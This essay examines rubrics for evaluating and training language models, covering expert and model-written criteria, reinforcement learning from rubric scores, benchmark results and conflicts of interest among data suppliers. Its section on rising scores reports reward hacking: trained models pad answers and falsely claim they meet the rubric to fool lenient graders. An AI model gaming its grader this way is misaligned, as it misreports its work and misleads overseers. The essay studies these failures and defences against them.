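For *Xpertbench*, the expert who set a task also wrote a reference answer. Claude Opus 4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro then drafted criteria from the question and that answer. The same expert or another one finished the rubric and set the weights, and a further expert in the field reviewed it. Senior specialists also checked about 30% of the tasks. ByteDance Seed says most rubrics have 15 to 40 criteria, but the average is 17, so many must be near the bottom of that range.

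This order leaves the hardest decisions to the expert. She decides what to recommend and which facts matter, and the model then only has to break her answer into statements that a grader can check.

The main concern is that an expert who reads a model's draft of 17 sensible criteria may correct each one and never ask what is missing. Sharma and colleagues call this anchoring. To avoid it, they had people write every ResearchRubrics criterion from scratch, and they criticise another benchmark, LiveResearchBench, for only having people review criteria that models wrote. But they didn't measure the effect, and no published study seems to have done so. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) covers a different situation, in which a model grader sees an earlier grader's score before giving its own.

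The effect could be large enough to matter. In the earlier example, a tax question has 24 requirements, and an adviser working alone lists 18 of them. Suppose a model's draft also covers 18. If she writes her own list before seeing the draft, she will on average have listed three-quarters of the six requirements it lacks, and the combined rubric will cover 22 or 23. If she starts from the draft and notices only a third of the missing six, the rubric will cover 20.

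A developer could measure anchoring by deleting a known requirement, such as the five-year condition, from some drafts and comparing how many experts restore it with how many include it when they write from scratch. Until someone does this, having experts write a short list before they open the draft is a precaution that takes little effort.

### Borrowing from experts' earlier rubrics

A model can also learn from rubrics that experts wrote for other questions. *RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) used a search tool to find the 20 HealthBench questions most similar to a new one, then showed a model the physicians' rubrics for those questions before it wrote its own.

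| | No examples | Rubrics for similar questions |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians' criteria that the model missed | 56% | 41% |
| Model's criteria with no match in the physicians' rubric | 56% | 42% |
| Pairs of the model's criteria that were too similar | 13% | 17% |
| Correlation with scores from physicians' rubrics (best version) | 0.43 | 0.55 |

The first three rows depend on a fairly loose automatic measure of similarity. A criterion with no match isn't necessarily wrong, since two physicians would also write somewhat different lists. Even so, the model missed about two-fifths of what the physicians wanted.

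In one question, a woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgery unit asks what to do if there are complications. The physicians' rubric gives points for telling her to raise her hips if the umbilical cord comes out first, and not to push the cord back. It takes away 10 points for recommending manoeuvres she can't perform on herself. Without examples, the model wrote 10 mostly generic criteria, such as listing danger signs and recommending a transfer. With examples, it wrote 12 that were more practical, including some about preparing for transport. Neither list mentions the cord or manoeuvres she can't perform on herself.

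The first list also contains a basic mistake. Five of its ten criteria have negative weights but describe good behaviour, such as "Avoids making definitive diagnoses without clinical assessment", at −2. If a grader takes the wording literally, an answer that does everything right earns 17 points and loses 17:

score = (17 − 17) / 17 = 0

The rubric the model wrote with examples has only one such criterion, at −10, so a perfect answer would score 47/57, or 0.82. Mistakes like these may help explain why the rubrics written without examples gave an average score of −0.035, compared with 0.366 for the physicians' rubrics. A simple program could catch most of them by searching for negative weights on criteria that begin with "avoids" or "does not". The model in this study, Qwen3-14B, is small, and a stronger one would probably make fewer mistakes.

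### Combining several writers

*Many Voices, One Reward* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model writing alone overlooks whole aspects of quality. In their method, Multi-Role Rubric Generation, one model writes three to seven criteria in each of five roles: user, domain expert, educator, AI researcher and linguist. A program then pools the lists and removes exact duplicates.

In one example, a user asks for the investment strategy and history of every company on the NASDAQ stock exchange. A single writer's rubric gives points for listing all the companies, which no answer could sensibly do. The five roles' rubric rewards admitting this and offering a method of analysis instead. On three collections of paired answers, the multi-role rubrics picked the better answer more often than the best alternative model-written rubrics did, by 3.1 to 16.4 percentage points.

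The NASDAQ rubric has its own weaknesses. Its nine criteria are worth 25 points, and 11 of those are for avoiding faults such as speculation, so a blank answer would score 44%. One sentence saying that the request is too broad would raise the score to at least 56%. The five roles are also all the same model, and telling it to write as a tax adviser doesn't teach it a condition of a tax relief that it has never learned.

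Zhu and colleagues had three models from different companies, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each write 20 to 30 criteria per question. A fourth model removed errors, grouped criteria that meant the same thing and kept only those that all three of the first models had proposed, up to ten per question. The researchers then added two general criteria about accuracy and appropriateness.

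Two medical experts rated criteria for 17 questions without knowing where the criteria came from. For each question, they saw one list from the full process and one of the same length from a single model, with 136 criteria from each source in total. Each cell gives the first expert's rating, then the second's.

| Share of criteria that were | Single model | Three models in agreement |
|---|---|---|
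| Medically valid | 98.5%, 98.5% | 100%, 100% |
| Clinically relevant | 86.8%, 86.0% | 99.3%, 99.3% |
| Limited to one requirement | 88.2%, 89.0% | 83.1%, 86.0% |
| Not repetitive | 97.8%, 93.4% | 95.6%, 90.4% |
| All four | 76.5%, 72.8% | 79.4%, 78.7% |

Only the difference in clinical relevance is statistically clear. The result is still impressive, because it means models can propose criteria that medical experts nearly always consider worth having. About a fifth of the criteria failed at least one of the four tests, mostly because they bundled requirements or repeated each other, which an editor can fix.

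The ratings don't show that the criteria are as good as an expert's, since the experts had no expert-written lists to compare them with. Like PRBench's acceptance rate, the ratings can't reveal omissions, and requiring unanimity makes omissions more likely. If each model independently has a 95% chance of proposing an obvious requirement, all three will propose it 86% of the time, but if the chance is 50% for a subtle requirement, all three will propose it only 12.5% of the time. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their rule can exclude useful criteria. Those may be the criteria a developer would hire a specialist to provide.

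### Expert and model rubrics on the same answers

Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues at Handshake AI (2026) made the most direct comparison so far in *Rubricon*. They scored answers from eight models with an expert's rubric and again with a model-written one, then checked whether the two rubrics ranked the answers the same way. Their own method did best of the six they tested.

| Benchmark | Expert material the writing model received | Rank correlation with expert rubric |
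|---|---|---|
| PRBench | Step-by-step reasoning | 0.516 |
| ProfBench | None | 0.424 |
| HealthBench | An example answer | 0.388 |
| ACE (consumer questions) | None | 0.385 |

The average correlation is 0.428, which means roughly that the two rubrics agree on which of two answers is better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation is highest for PRBench, where the model could read an expert's reasoning before writing anything.

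Some of the gap may reflect the experts' personal standards. Each task has only one expert rubric, so nobody knows how closely a second expert's would match it. Expert rubrics can also be flawed. Tkachenko and colleagues left out ProfBench's chemistry tasks after finding vague criteria and inconsistent requirements for numerical precision.

Their results also show which steps improve a model's rubric. The method starts with five drafts and keeps the one that best separates a strong model's answers from a weak model's. The average correlation at this stage was 0.364, and adding criteria from the other four drafts didn't raise it. The largest single gain, from 0.362 to 0.388, came from having a model write deliberately bad answers that the rubric might overlook, then turning their defects into new criteria. This automates the worst-answer test that an expert can do by hand. Later steps, including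 a second round, raised the correlation to 0.428.

One of those later steps deletes any criterion that the weak model meets clearly more often than the strong model does. This usually removes bad criteria, but it would also delete a correct criterion if the strong model had the misconception.

Model-written rubrics can also be tested against human preferences. *RubricBench* (2026) contains 1,147 pairs of answers, each with a human-written rubric. The pairs were chosen because features such as length and formatting favor the worse answer. Zhu and colleagues cite it as evidence of a substantial gap between expert and model rubrics. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), which tries to close that gap, uses a fully automated baseline. The grader reads only the question, writes four to seven criteria and then applies them. Rubricon's more elaborate rubrics picked the answer that people preferred 59.8%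 of the time, counting only pairs with clearly different scores.

Automated criteria do better at ranking whole systems, because errors on individual tasks partly cancel out. In *CalibratedRubric*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) report a correlation of 0.88 with a human ranking of systems that write financial research. *CalibratedRubric* extends FinResearchBench II, a benchmark that kept a criterion only if every model grader agreed on every report. With three graders and ten systems, that rule kept about a quarter of the criteria. *CalibratedRubric* instead keeps criteria on which graders usually agree.

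On JudgmentBench's legal tasks, this filter raised agreement with human marks from a kappa of 0.604 to 0.743. It also helps shorten rubrics. For one group of financial tasks, 49 well-chosen criteria produced almost the same ranking of systems as the full set, while random selection needed 131 criteria to do so. But Chen and colleagues note that the method "cannot recover dimensions absent from the candidate pool". An expert may also reject a criterion that graders apply consistently.

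### Which parts a model can take over

The evidence supports having a model do much of the drafting and checking, as long as an expert decides what a good answer requires. The tax adviser would write her recommendation and a short list of requirements. A model could turn these into separate criteria, check that each weight has the right sign, and look for gaps in the criteria by writing bad answers that score well. She would then decide which gaps are real. If graders disagreed about a criterion, she would clarify it with an example of her own, because a model could make the wording clearer but misstate what she meant.

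The expert should also have the final say on the weights and on any criterion that only one model or colleague proposed. Agreement among models is a reasonable way to find obvious requirements, but a lack of agreement is poor evidence that a criterion is unnecessary. Tkachenko and colleagues also recommend that experts always review and improve the rubrics their method produces.

That may be unaffordable for thousands of questions. A developer could instead let models write all the rubrics and have experts write their own for a random sample, without seeing the models' versions. Having experts do this for 100 of the 5,166 questions in ConRub-Med would cost about $94,000 at the rates used above. If the experts' rubrics repeatedly contained a serious requirement that the models had missed, the developer would know which kinds of question still needed an expert.

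## Using rubric scores to train models and to predict real work

Unlike testing, training with a rubric changes the model. The rubric score becomes the reward, and training adjusts the model in whatever way raises that score. The model may learn to warn the owner about the five-year condition, or it may learn to write sentences that a grader mistakes for a warning.

### From marks to a reward

Most of the training experiments described here use an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to the same question, usually between 4 and 16. A model grader marks each one against the question's rubric, and a program turns the marks into a score. The algorithm then measures how far each answer is above or below the rest of its group:

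advantage = (score − group's average score) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Training makes the wording of above-average answers more likely and the wording of below-average answers less likely. The developer repeats this for hundreds of steps with many questions.

Suppose a model writes four answers to the owner's question about her warehouse, and they score 0.85, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.35. The average is 0.60 and the standard deviation is about 0.18, so the advantages are +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. If the highest-scoring answer is the only one that states the five-year condition, the model becomes more likely to state it. It also becomes more likely to repeat everything else in that answer, including any mistakes, because one score covers the whole answer.

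Since the algorithm compares answers only within a group, a criterion has no effect when every answer misses it, however large its weight. A grader that is equally generous to every answer also does little harm. An answer that fools the grader does more harm. Suppose 16 answers all deserve 0.50, but one gets 1.00. The group's average rises by only 0.03, too little to notice in a benchmark result. But that answer has an advantage of +3.9, while the others have −0.3, so training pushes the model hard towards whatever fooled the grader.

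### What training on rubrics gains

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubric scores to train models on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. OpenAI models wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each question, working from a reference answer. A model with 7 billion parameters then wrote 16 answers per question, and GPT-4o-mini graded them. The best rubric-trained version scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench than a model trained on GPT-4o-mini's plain ratings from 1 to 10. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, it scored up to 7% higher. These gains are relative, so a 31% gain would raise a score of 0.20 to about 0.26.

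In that version, the grader read all the criteria and gave the answer one overall rating instead of adding up weights. A version with the same generic criteria for every question did worse, which supports writing a separate rubric for each question.

In a smaller experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained models on 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested them on 1,000 others, which allowed a comparison with the physicians' own rubrics.

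| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Plain rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Rating by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

The physicians' rubrics did about as well as those a model wrote from a reference answer. This suggests that, for training, an expert may contribute as much by writing or approving a good answer as by writing the criteria. But GPT-4o-mini graded answers in both training and testing, so some of the gains on HealthBench may come from fitting that grader. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is more reliable evidence because multiple-choice questions have an answer key.

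Later projects put more research into each rubric. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026) had a model search for facts, constraints and common mistakes before writing the criteria. Training on GPT-5's rubrics for only 1,000 questions raised their model's score from 69.9 to 73.7 on ResearchQA, a collection of scholarly questions, and from 39.4 to 43.0 on DeepResearchBench, which tests long reports. Rival systems trained on 16,000 to 90,000 examples scored lower. But their model beat all those rivals on ResearchQA even before any rubric training, so the rubrics explain only part of its lead. Training on the benchmarks' own criteria worked nearly as well, with scores of 73.2 and 42.6.

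In *DEEPRUBRIC*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) gather evidence before writing the research question. A model breaks a topic into smaller and smaller questions and finds documents that answer each one. It then uses these to write both a research question and a rubric, so that the rubric rewards what the question asks for. The model they trained on about 9,000 of these pairs matched DR Tulu, an earlier system, with roughly a thirteenth of the computing time for reinforcement learning. Half of the reward came from the rubric, and the rest came from format, citations and use of the search tool.

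This order prevents the common fault of penalising an answer for omitting something the question gave no reason to include. It seems less suited to teaching a model to raise points a client didn't know to ask about, such as whether a sale would end a tax relief. Neither project had experts write its new criteria.

### How scores rise without better answers

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) uses the term "rubric exploitation" for answers that score well while violating the spirit of the criteria, for example by listing every point that might earn credit. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained a small model on medical rubrics and then graded its HealthBench answers. The model's score on each conversation's own criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of physicians' criteria, which concern whether an answer makes the right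 decision for the user, fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which requires the answer not to bury its advice to seek care. Shortening the answers by 42% didn't raise the score on the physicians' criteria, so length was more a symptom of the problem than the cause. Two model graders given no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, in 66% and 94% of comparisons. But both nearly always preferred the trained model's creative writing, perhaps because extra detail in a story rarely hides an urgent decision.

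A model can also get a high score by claiming that it has met the requirements. *OPD Before RL* describes a model trained first to imitate answers from a larger model that could see the rubric, then trained on rubric scores. When asked to derive a physics formula, it wrote that the answer was at least 7,000 words long, that each section was clearly labelled and that "The response meets the rubric criteria." The grader gave it full marks, but gave 0.648 to a differently trained model that set out part of the derivation.

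By the end of training, about three-quarters of the first model's answers contained language of this kind. When the researchers told the same grader to regrade those answers and give no credit for claims alone, the model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

The most thorough study of lenient graders is *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026). The researchers trained models with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, then had three stronger models check the marks. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the three on 83% of medical criteria. Agreement was lower on the criteria that it newly marked as met at each stage of training. All three stronger models rejected 39% of these new marks early on and 65% by the end.

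Agreement measured on ordinary answers, as in the studies of model graders described earlier, is therefore a poor guide to how a grader will perform in training. The model learns to produce more of the answers that the grader gets wrong. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the stronger models rejected only 15–21% of the new marks in medicine, and the share didn't grow.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted over 53,000 wrongly credited criteria by the kind of mistake. In 36%, the answer met only part of a criterion with several requirements. In 35%, the grader inferred something the answer didn't state, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The proportions were almost the same for both graders. Splitting criteria that contain several requirements might therefore prevent up to about a third of the mistakes without a better grader.

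In *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini's scores for a medical model rose to 72% during training, while scores from a stronger grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then declined. Sonnet may be stricter, which could explain its lower scores but not why they fell while GPT-4o-mini's rose. GPT-4o-mini was also the grader in *Rubrics as Rewards*, so the doubt about that study's HealthBench gains is serious.

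Even a grader that applies every criterion correctly can reward a worse answer if the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model before and after training with the better grader. The three stronger models chose the trained version on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubrics, but chose the untrained version on 78.4% when they didn't. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

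A likely reason is that 90% of the weight in those rubrics rewarded an answer for including something, and under 9% depended on whether the answer was true or left something out. An expert can list the facts an answer about a fever needs, but can't list every way it might mislead a parent. HealthBench's rubrics are more balanced, with corresponding shares of 76% and 23%.

Models made almost all the judgements behind these results, which is a weakness. Mahmoud and colleagues checked their panel against human experts on individual criteria, but no physicians compared the answers before and after training. The experiments also used small models, so they can't show how often the same thing happens in the leading chatbots.

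### Which defences help

A developer who knows about a trick can counter it with a negative criterion or a rule for the grader. Telling the grader to ignore claims of compliance exposed the empty physics answers, and the developer could have used the same instruction from the start of training. But the model might then learn another trick, which someone would also have to notice.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tries a more general defence. It trains on the all-or-nothing groups of criteria described earlier and adds a failure clause to each group, which cancels the credit if the answer makes a specified error, such as delaying urgent care. In the tax rubric, the five-year condition, the resulting bill and the recommendation could form one group. An answer that got all three right would still earn nothing for the group if it also told the owner that she could sell at any time.

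*Rubric Dropout* instead removes a random selection of criteria from the reward at every step. A model that opens each answer with a tidy summary to satisfy a "well organised" criterion gets credit for it only some of the time. If two criteria reward the same trick and each has a 50% chance of removal, both are removed only 25% of the time, so a second version removes similar criteria together.

| Defence | Measure | Without it | With it | For comparison |
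|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped criteria with failure clauses | Score on physicians' separate criteria | 26.0 | 36.8 | 54.1 before training |
| Removing about half the criteria at random | Stronger grader's score on ResearchQA, late in training | 50.4 | 57.4 | 67.5 at the peak of ordinary training |

Both defences help, but neither matches the figure in the last column. Grouped criteria with failure clauses recovered about 38% of what training had lost. Most of that seems to come from the grouping, because grouped criteria without the clauses recovered about a third. Giving one overall score with the whole rubric in view recovered nearly 40%, which agrees with Gunjal and colleagues' finding that overall ratings made the best reward.

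The second row suggests that stopping in time matters more than using dropout. A developer that stopped ordinary training at its peak, near step 200, would have had a better model than one that trained with dropout until step 600. The training score doesn't show when the peak occurs, so the developer needs a second grader. Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs 20 times as much per word as GPT-4o-mini, but it only has to grade a sample every 20 steps or so.

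Mahmoud and colleagues found a way to detect the peak without a second grader. They showed the model the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood rises while the model is learning to meet the rubric's criteria and levels off or falls when that learning stops. In all their main runs, the likelihood peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the stronger models' scores.

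Developers can also revise the criteria as the model changes. DR Tulu uses the model's latest answers to write new criteria, but Zhu, Wei and colleagues got similar results with fixed criteria, so the benefit isn't clear. Revision is risky if the model being trained writes its own criteria. Mei and colleagues had models do this in rounds, and two or three rounds generally helped. When they deliberately trained a larger model beyond that point, its average score on research tasks fell from 51.3 to 22.7 in the fourth round, and training broke down in the fifth.

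A warning sign appeared one round earlier, when the share of answers scoring almost exactly 0 or 1 rose from 5% to 20%. Mei and colleagues recommend stopping when this share exceeds 15% or twice its previous value, whichever is higher.

Fixing a rubric before training starts takes less work than fixing it later. *RubricArmor* (2026) takes this approach, and an expert can do the same by hand with the worst-answer test. Regardless of how the developer trains the model, the final test needs a grader that was not used in training. It also needs some new criteria or an overall judgement by experts, because a new grader using the old rubric will still miss whatever that rubric leaves out.

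### Where scores stand

When Akyürek and colleagues released PRBench in November 2025, the best models scored 0.39 on its hardest finance questions and 0.37 on its hardest legal ones. Newer tests require finished work instead of advice, so their scores don't show how much models have improved since then.

A model's score on accounting tasks means little without the cost. In Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp*, Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 56.4% with a budget of $50 per task and 11.8% with a budget of $1. At the $50 budget, Muse Spark 1.1 came within four points of Fable's score but spent about $5 per attempt, compared with Fable's $32.

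AA-Briefcase, by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, has 91 rubric-graded tasks from simulated office projects that each last several weeks. Fable 5 came first here too but fully solved only 3% of the tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. Stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details that required combining several documents, much like the research agents in ResearchRubrics.

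The latest models may do better, but many of their published results come from their developers. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures for its November release. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on *Agents' Last Exam*, at about 5% of the estimated cost. It also passed more than twice as many tasks on Harvey LAB-AA, a legal test that gives zero for a material error such as an invented citation. Fable's score on *Agents' Last Exam* excluded nine of the 122 tasks because a different model had replaced Fable on them.

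Average scores and pass rates can also differ widely, as in the health benchmarks above. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* reports both. If each task has 20 criteria and a model has an independent 90% chance of meeting each one, it averages 90% but completes only 12% of tasks (0.9^20). For 58% of the tasks in the accounting test, no model produced a full solution in any attempt.

Neither the pass rate nor the share of criteria met directly measures usefulness. A pass rate can be too strict, because an accountant can quickly correct a badly formatted total. But a set of accounts that meets 56% of the criteria doesn't save 56% of the work, because someone has to find the errors first.

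### Comparing scores with overall judgements

OpenAI's GDPval avoids this problem by having experts judge the work as a whole. They compare a model's work with a human professional's, on tasks that take a professional seven hours on average and sometimes weeks. The experts can consider anything that matters to them, including structure, style and relevance. The main result is how often the model wins. Each judgment is an expert's preference label, with the same strengths and limits as the lawyers' choices in JudgmentBench. OpenAI has since developed a second version, which it uses internally.

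The Remote Labor Index judges work more as a client would. Its projects are real freelance jobs in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human evaluators decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gave results for three models in July 2026, and Anthropic reported newer results when it released Fable 5.2 in November.

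| Model | Share of projects done at least as well as the professional |
|---|---|
| Best at launch, October 2025 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | about 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Fable 5 averaged 56.4% on a rubric-graded accounting test but matched the professional on 15.8% of freelance projects. The tasks are too different for the gap to show how much rubrics overstate usefulness. Measuring that would require clients to judge the same work that graders had scored with a rubric.

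The research group Epoch AI has come closer to this by testing models on its own staff's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, argue that benchmarks and economic effects diverge partly because benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade and because developers sometimes train models to do well on them. Epoch's tasks include designing graphics and planning research projects. The first round had 11 tasks, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), and the leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

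*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) compares two newer models that were roughly level on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. When Epoch graded their work by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. An employer who relied on the index would have missed this 17-point difference.

Epoch's hand grading also used a rubric, so this result doesn't show that human judgement is better than rubrics. The differences were that the tasks came from real jobs and that people who knew those jobs did the marking. The result therefore supports using rubrics carefully, but it is evidence against trusting a combined index to predict performance in a particular job.

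A handful of tasks is too few to measure the gap precisely. Suppose the second round also had 11 tasks, and the difference between the two models had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks. The average difference would then have a standard error of about 7.5 points (25/√11), and the true gap could plausibly be from 2 to 32 points. Epoch's work also has little in common with a hospital's or a law firm's, and Astra scored higher on the legal test, according to OpenAI's figures.

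None of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, even though one earned 82% of the marks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, as many model graders do.

Training on graders' scores might explain some of the difference between the two leading models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. That would fit both Astra's benchmark results and its lower marks from Epoch, but it is one observer's impression, and OpenAI hasn't published the experiments that would test it.

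An index also depends on which tests go into it. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, a Turkish news report, describes three versions of Artificial Analysis's index that appeared within about a week. Although neither model had changed, Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by 66 points to 61 in the first version and by 57 to 55 in the second, then tied with it at 53 in the third.

### Public rubrics and private tests

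HealthBench's conversations and rubrics are public, and researchers train on them. *OPD Before RL* used 4,500 of the 5,000 conversations for training and 500 for its main test, and Gunjal and colleagues made a similar split. This is a fair way to compare training methods, but it favours the trained models over models that never trained on HealthBench. Many conversations share criteria, so the trained models have already practised meeting the standards used in the test.

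Leaking a rubric does more damage than leaking a question, because the rubric also contains the answer. A model trained on the tax adviser's rubric could learn to mention a saving of 40,000 euros, a five-year condition and a bill of 120,000 euros whenever someone asks about moving a warehouse. The adviser could test for this by changing the condition to seven years and the sale to year six. A model that had memorised the rubric would probably say the sale was safe, because year six is after the original five-year condition ends.

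Keeping the tasks private prevents most leaks. Artificial Analysis publishes one AA-Briefcase scenario as a demonstration and bases the official results on four others. To stop models from memorising answers, it also raised the share of hidden tests in its index from 20% to 45% across the same three versions, and it plans to raise it further.

Outsiders can't find mistakes in a private rubric. Readers can see the odd trigger of 186% in PRBench's treasury question only because Scale AI published the rubric. In October, Epoch reviewed eight benchmarks. It verified one, judged three to be flawed, and didn't have enough information to decide on the other four. An organisation that wants to keep its tasks secret could let an independent reviewer inspect a random sample, then replace the tasks in that sample.

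### Firms that sell data and publish tests

Several of the best-known professional benchmarks come from companies that also sell expert data to AI developers. Scale AI produced PRBench and ResearchRubrics, and Mercor produces the APEX series. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer test by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The test's 206 tasks, in fields such as law, chip design and trading, came from 14 data suppliers.

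Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* makes the case for more tests of this kind. Mercor matched the tasks in 29 benchmarks to an official list of American occupations and found that only 208 of the 923 occupations had a task with five or more test questions. It estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage. The benchmarks cover lawyers' work well, for example, but hardly cover the work of legal secretaries and court clerks.

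The map's findings are a reason to buy more of what Mercor sells, and Mercor chose the 29 benchmarks, including its own. It excluded tests that leading models have largely solved and limited how many it included from each field. Mercor acknowledges that an incomplete list makes coverage look lower than it is, so the 90% figure is probably too high, but the missing benchmarks are unlikely to change the overall conclusion.

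There is also a practical argument for letting these firms publish tests, which is that they already have the experts. Few universities could pay the $2 million or more in wages that a collection the size of PRBench might require, and a developer that published its own test would have a more obvious conflict of interest.

A data supplier has a subtler conflict of interest, because low scores show that models need more expert data, and higher scores after a purchase suggest that the data worked. A supplier can also favour its customers without leaking any questions. If the same experts write a benchmark and a developer's training rubrics, following the same instructions, the developer's model will learn their habits, such as always expecting a named case or a numerical trigger. It will then score higher on the benchmark than an equally useful model trained on someone else's data.

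None of these sources shows that this has happened. Suppliers could make it easier to rule out by disclosing which of the tested companies are customers, using different experts for tests and training data, and having another organisation write and grade part of the test. If customers' models did better only on the part the supplier wrote and graded, the advantage would probably have come from the training data.
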